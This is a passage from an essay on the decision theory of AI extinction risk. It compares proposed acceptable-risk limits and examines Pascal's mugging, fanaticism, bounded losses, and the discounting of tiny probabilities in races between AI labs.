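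Aaronson's proposed limit for AI is 2 percent, more than 6,000 times Compton's figure. Aaronson defends it with the argument from background risk, that many other things threaten humanity and AI might save people from them. Häggström declines to name a limit but places it far above 1 in 10³⁰ and far below the present risk, which Häggström judges to be in double-digit percentages. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths and calls that a lot for a single product, but doesn't treat the calculation as decisive.

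Polls on AI have mostly asked what conditions development should meet, not how much risk people would accept. Roussel and colleagues cite one in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Someone could agree with that whether they take "safe" to mean no risk or a risk no greater than that of flying.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, also does not require the risk to be zero. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably and strong public support. The first condition concerns the size of the risk, and the second concerns consent. Compton and Aaronson could both have signed the statement and still disagreed about any system whose risk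 lay between three in a million and 2 percent.

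## Tiny probabilities and Pascalian arguments

Someone who accepts that a small enough risk of extinction can be worth taking still has to decide how to treat tiny risks. If L is large enough, even these carry a large expected loss, so the decision can depend on a danger that nobody really believes in.

### A mugger without a gun

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and offers Blaise Pascal a deal instead. If Pascal hands over the 10 livres in his wallet, the mugger will use magic powers to repay him the next day in extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has such powers, and would use them to keep any promise, at one in 10 quadrillion. He values his 10 livres at one happy day. The mugger therefore promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives Pascal an expected 100 days in exchange for one. Pascal finds no flaw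 in the mathematics and gives up his wallet.

The promise is finite, so doubts about infinity don't help Pascal. If he makes a mistake, it is agreeing on a probability before he hears how much the mugger will promise. He is more careful earlier in the dialogue, when he allows a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would bring him 100 livres but a much lower chance of 20,000, because he doubts the mugger has that much money. If the probability he assigned always fell at least as fast as the promise grew, no promise would persuade him. But when the mugger claims to use magic, it is hard to see why a promise of ten times as many happy days should always be ten times less believable.

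Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had invented the case and its name two years earlier. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger in his version threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. This threat is closer to the loss L in the contest models.

Suppose a stranger writes to an AI lab that its next training run will end humanity unless the lab waits a month. The lab puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion. On Pettigrew's figure of 10 billion billion years of human life to come, the expected loss is 1,000 years of life, or about a dozen lives. The lab may decide that a month's delay would do more harm than that, but if L has no limit, the stranger can always write again and describe a future long enough for the expected loss to outweigh the delay. A lab that gave lexical priority to avoiding extinction would wait after the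 first letter, because it would put any reduction in extinction risk ahead of the harm from delay.

Waiting might also end humanity for some equally strange reason, but the two risks cancel out only if their probabilities are almost exactly equal. At these stakes, a difference of one in 10 quadrillion between them is worth 1,000 years of life, and nobody can estimate probabilities that finely.

The problem can also arise without magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint, relying on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act could change it.

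### Reckless, timid or going in circles

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the difficulty doesn't depend on expected utility theory. In their example, you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999. Then he offers 100 years, with the probability cut by another 0.1 percent, and so on. Each swap looks like an improvement. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket is good for a number of years that has 50,000 zeros, but it has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

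The same stepwise argument applies to losses. A 99.9 percent chance of losing ten lives seems worse than the certain loss of one, and a 99.8 percent chance of losing a hundred seems worse still. After fifty thousand such steps, a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of an unimaginably large loss is apparently worse than one certain death.

There are three ways to respond:

- Accept the last step along with the others. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, though most writers now call it fanaticism.
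- Refuse some step, even though the change in probability is tiny and the payoff could be as large as you like. This is timidity.
- Deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each ticket can then be better than the one before while the first is better than the last, so whichever ticket you hold, there is another you would prefer.

An expected utility maximiser is fanatical if and only if their utility is unbounded. A modeller who uses expected utility and sets no limit on L is therefore committed to fanaticism about losses.

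Timidity also has odd results, even though it sounds like common sense. Take a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Now suppose a successful rescue instead saves 10,000 people 99 times out of 100 and 999 people the other time. That is surely better. Saving 100,000 people 99 times out of 100 and 998 the other time would be better still. After 1,000 such changes, the rescue has a 9.9 percent chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. Every change was an obvious improvement, yet a timid person may have to say that the original chance was at least as good as the final one.

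### The argument for fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* starts with a choice between two charities that could receive a $2,000 donation. One would certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. The other researches computing with positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the far future, and the donation would have a tiny chance of making it possible to create infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson's intuition is against the second charity, but Wilkinson thinks intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million.

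Wilkinson mainly argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. Someone who rejects fanaticism must let their choice between two charities depend on events that neither charity can affect, including how life went in ancient Egypt. In some cases, they must also reject a ranking of two options that they already know they would accept if they learned more.

Beckstead and Thomas make a similar argument about distant galaxies. It relies on separability, the principle that distant events no one can influence should not affect which local option is better. Russell (2021) shows in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that this principle leads to a contradiction.

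1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. Lottery W creates 2 happy lives if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on.
2. Lottery X has the same probabilities but creates one life fewer each time: 1, 3, 7 and so on. So W is better than X. Lottery Y has the same odds as X but takes place in a distant galaxy.
3. By separability, running W in both places is better than running X here and Y there.
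4. Now toss one extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates twice W's number minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y change places. Each still has the right odds, but together they always create exactly twice W's number.

The two combinations therefore have the same total however the coins land, so neither can be better. Russell concludes that the general principle can't support fanaticism, although a version restricted to simpler gambles still can. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and finds every consistent view very strange.

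### How small the probabilities are

People can worry about AGI without settling this dispute if the probabilities aren't tiny, and most published estimates are far from tiny. Roussel and colleagues reported in May 2026 that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 percent. They also give a 15 percent figure for catastrophe, but it comes from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, so it can't reflect the rapid progress since then.

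Some figures are much higher. The AI Futures Project's scenario, from which Gan takes a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, still has a risk of about 40 percent if the government caps the risk that each company may run. Both figures are judgments in a worked example. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen 2023) uses a deliberately cautious 0.1 percent for the risk of extinction from AI in the next hundred years, which is still 10 trillion times the chance that Pascal gives his mugger.

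A single actor can remove only part of the risk. In Gan's model, each of three identical labs produces a third of the danger. If one lab stopped adding to the danger and the others didn't change, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 60 percent, or from 25 to about 17.5 percent. A government or large donor has less effect. Kosonen assumes that spending $1 billion on AI safety would remove a hundredth of the 0.1 percent risk, a reduction of one in 100,000. A $10,000 donation would then reduce the risk by about one in 10 billion.

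| Choice | Change in the probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| One of three racing labs stops adding to the danger | 7.5 to 15 percentage points |
| $1 billion for AI safety | 1 in 100,000 |
| Volunteering for a US presidential campaign | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million |
| $10,000 for AI safety | 1 in 10 billion |
| Giving Bostrom's mugger the wallet | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

The campaign figures come from *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, a forum post replying to the journalist Dylan Matthews. Matthews had called the case for funding AI safety a Pascal's mugging and doubted that anyone could tell a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of success from a 10⁻⁵⁰ one. The post argues that being uncertain about a probability is no reason to think it is tiny, and that nobody dismisses campaigning as a mugging. A commenter objects that it is still hard to put a lower limit on what a small donation achieves, and that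 safety research might even bring dangerous AI sooner. This objection is reasonable for a donor, but a lab can take much less comfort from it because the lab is building the dangerous system itself.

The donor's small probability can still matter a great deal if L is large. A *Summary* of Kosonen's paper puts the number of future people at 12 trillion if humanity lasts another 87,000 years. If a $10,000 donation cut the risk of extinction by one in 10 billion, it would save 1,200 future lives on average, compared with 2.5 if the money were spent on malaria nets. But the donation will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives, so anyone who ignores probabilities that small would buy the nets.

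Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it difficult to reject projects with a tiny chance of vast benefits without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. Kokotajlo also thinks it naive to insist that preventing extinction should come first even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

Pascalian reasoning starts to matter for people with very little influence, and for players who, fearing extinction, have already made the remaining risk tiny. The race as a whole isn't Pascalian, and neither is the choice of a leading lab whose conduct changes the risk by several percentage points.

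### Limits on the loss, and limitless prizes

The simplest way to stop the mugger is to limit how bad any outcome can be. If no loss can count for more than 10,000 times the prize, a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of extinction adds an expected loss of at most a trillionth of the prize, and the lab can ignore the stranger's letter. In the effort contest, where all effort adds to the risk, the limit makes L finite again. Two players whose L is at that limit run a risk of 0.005 percent.

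But the limit brings back the dependence on distant events. Suppose that all losses together can count for at most 100V, and that human extinction alone counts for 99V. Two players then run a risk of 0.5 percent. They later learn that an equally large civilisation in another galaxy died out long ago. That loss already accounts for 99V of the limit, so human extinction can add at most 1V. If the prize is still worth V to them, the equilibrium risk rises to at least 25 percent, although nothing on Earth has changed. Counting only losses on Earth wouldn't fully solve the problem, because earlier disasters here could count towards the limit in the same way.

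A limit on how bad an outcome can be also makes people gamble with very large losses. On the same scale, a 98 percent chance of losing two civilisations counts for at most 98V, so it ranks as better than losing one for certain. Beckstead and Thomas find it especially hard to believe that badness has a limit, since further years of suffering don't seem to matter less when many have come before.

A fanatical player avoids these results by leaving L unlimited, but has no reason to limit the prize either. Suppose L is a billion times V, so that two players in the effort contest run a risk of 5 in 10 billion. Both then come to believe there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the winner's AGI will learn to run blissful minds on positronium, which would be worth 10²⁴ times the ordinary prize. The expected prize rises to about a trillion V, a thousand times L, and the equilibrium risk rises to almost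 50 percent.

An even larger and equally far-fetched loss would bring it down again. As with prizes and losses that grow together, only the ratio matters, and for a fanatic the ratio depends on the largest prize and loss anyone has proposed so far. Fanaticism therefore doesn't reliably support caution, since a player who would pause because of a one-in-a-quadrillion danger should also be willing to race for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of paradise.

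### Racing up to the threshold

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, would ignore both stories by treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Philosophers call this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. Monton defends it on the grounds that people who maximise expected utility can "needlessly end up (with high probability) poor and on death's door".

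Writers disagree about the threshold below which a probability can be ignored. In the 18th century the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, because that is the chance that a 56-year-old will die on a given day, and most people ignore that risk. Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton thinks the choice is subjective, within reason.

When L is very large, a threshold makes both players work harder. Suppose L is again a billion times V and there is no background risk, but both players treat any probability of extinction up to one in a million as zero. At the old equilibrium, where the risk is 5 in 10 billion, extra effort improves a player's odds of winning and seems to add no danger. Both therefore increase their effort until the total risk reaches one in a million. They stop there because beyond that point they count the whole expected loss, 1,000V.

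| Severity ratio L/V | Risk without a threshold | Risk with a one-in-a-million threshold | Each player's true expected loss with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5V |
| 1 million | 5 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 1V |
| 1 billion | 5 in 10 billion | 1 in a million | 1,000V |
| 1 trillion | 5 in 10 trillion | 1 in a million | 1,000,000V |

The threshold makes no difference to players with moderate losses, who face a risk well above it. Once L is far above roughly 500,000V, increasing it further no longer slows the race. The expected loss never exceeded half the prize without the threshold, but with it the expected loss grows in proportion to L, and the players count that loss as zero.

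The threshold also rewards moving first, so the players in effect race to use up the risk that both ignore. Once the total risk reaches one in a million, any division of the effort is an equilibrium. A lab that has taken nine-tenths of that risk keeps a 90 percent chance of the prize, because a rival that tried to catch up would push the total over the threshold.

When the total risk is at the threshold, players who ignore small probabilities care enormously about even smaller increases in it. Either player would give up almost 1,000V to prevent the risk from rising by one in a trillion, but nothing to cut it from one in a million to zero. Discounting therefore violates continuity, as lexical priority does.

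Another problem is deciding what the threshold applies to. Suppose a lab's project has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction, and the lab lists 100,000 equally likely ways this could happen. Each has a probability of one in 2 million, so a lab that discounted them separately could ignore the whole risk by describing it in enough detail. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, tail discounting, which ignores the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes except to break ties. Dividing the risk into smaller parts then makes no difference, because extinction is equally bad however it happens.

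Under tail discounting, though, whether players ignore extinction depends, oddly, on the chance of something worse. If nothing is worse than extinction, they ignore the risk of it up to the threshold, as before. But if there is already a one-in-100,000 chance of something worse, such as a future full of suffering, extinction is no longer at the very end of the range of outcomes, so players count it in full and the equilibrium risk falls back to 5 in 10 billion. Kosonen thinks outcomes worse than extinction are likely enough that tail discounting wouldn't lead anyone to ignore extinction.

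Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise rule for choosing which small probabilities to ignore either still leads to fanatical choices in some cases or makes preferences cyclic. This holds even if the threshold varies with the context.

Nicholas Smith defends a milder kind of discounting, meant mainly for games with infinitely many possible results, such as Russell's coin lottery. According to Wilkinson, Smith prefers a reading on which the threshold in any gamble with finitely many outcomes is lower than the probability of the least likely one. A lab whose choice could end in victory, defeat or extinction would then ignore none of these outcomes. Discounting of this kind would not make the race more dangerous, but someone who followed it would still give the mugger the wallet.

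### Ten thousand risks that nobody counts

If the total risk from AI is close to 5 percent, it is far above every threshold mentioned so far, and a player who discounts only improbable outcomes must count it in full. To justify ignoring it, players would have to apply the threshold to their own contribution to the risk rather than to the total.

Suppose 10,000 AI projects each add an independent risk of one in two million. If each project treats risks below one in a million as zero, it ignores its own contribution and goes ahead. Together the projects carry a risk of about 0.5 percent, which is 5,000 times the threshold. If the loss L is a billion times the prize V, each project that competes for the prize imposes an expected loss of 500V on itself and 500V on each of the others.

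Kosonen describes the same failure in disaster prevention. An asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless it is stopped, and each of many defence systems has a tiny chance of stopping it. If they all fired, one would probably succeed. But firing has a small downside, and an operator who ignores tiny probabilities sees no benefit to outweigh it. If every operator reasons this way, nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

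Kosonen's remedy is to ask whether everyone together has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. If the 10,000 projects shared a threshold of one in a million, each would be allowed a risk of only one in 10 billion, and each project's risk would be 5,000 times that limit. Monton and Smith already recommend something similar for one person's choices over time. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests comparing the total risk with the threshold and then adopting a policy, as people do with seatbelts. If a seatbelt has a one-in-10-million chance of saving your life on any one trip, it has about a 0.5 percent chance over 50,000 trips.

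Extending this from one person to many is harder because a lab can't decide what 9,999 other projects will do, whereas one person can decide to wear a seatbelt on every trip. A commenter on the *Summary* of Kosonen's paper asks why someone who cares only about consequences should consider the combined effect of choices that other people will make anyway. It is also unclear who belongs in the group, a problem that also arose when courts or labs had to share a limit on risk. A lab's duty would depend on how many others faced a similar choice, which the lab may be unable to know, and adding up the choices of enough people could leave no probability small enough to discount.

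One possible answer comes from evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about what will happen. If the labs think alike, a lab that decides to ignore its small risk has evidence that thousands of others will do the same, and should consider the 0.5 percent. This answer is weaker if the labs reason differently. Finite weights avoid the issue, because a lab that multiplied its own 5 in 10 million by an L of a billion V would find an expected loss of 500V and stop, whatever it thought about the others.

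Kosonen argues that, despite the objections, discounting tiny probabilities doesn't justify neglecting extinction. If people should consider the combined effect of their actions, the risk is too large to ignore. If they shouldn't, discounting leads to disasters like the asteroid, which is a good reason to reject it.

Judging choices together does at least distinguish most AI risks from the mugging. The mugger either has magic powers or doesn't, so even if a billion people paid, the chance that any of them would receive the reward would still be one in 10 quadrillion. The risks from the 10,000 projects add up to 0.5 percent only because they are independent. If the only danger were a flaw common to all the projects, the total risk would stay at 5 in 10 million, and every project could go ahead even under a shared threshold.
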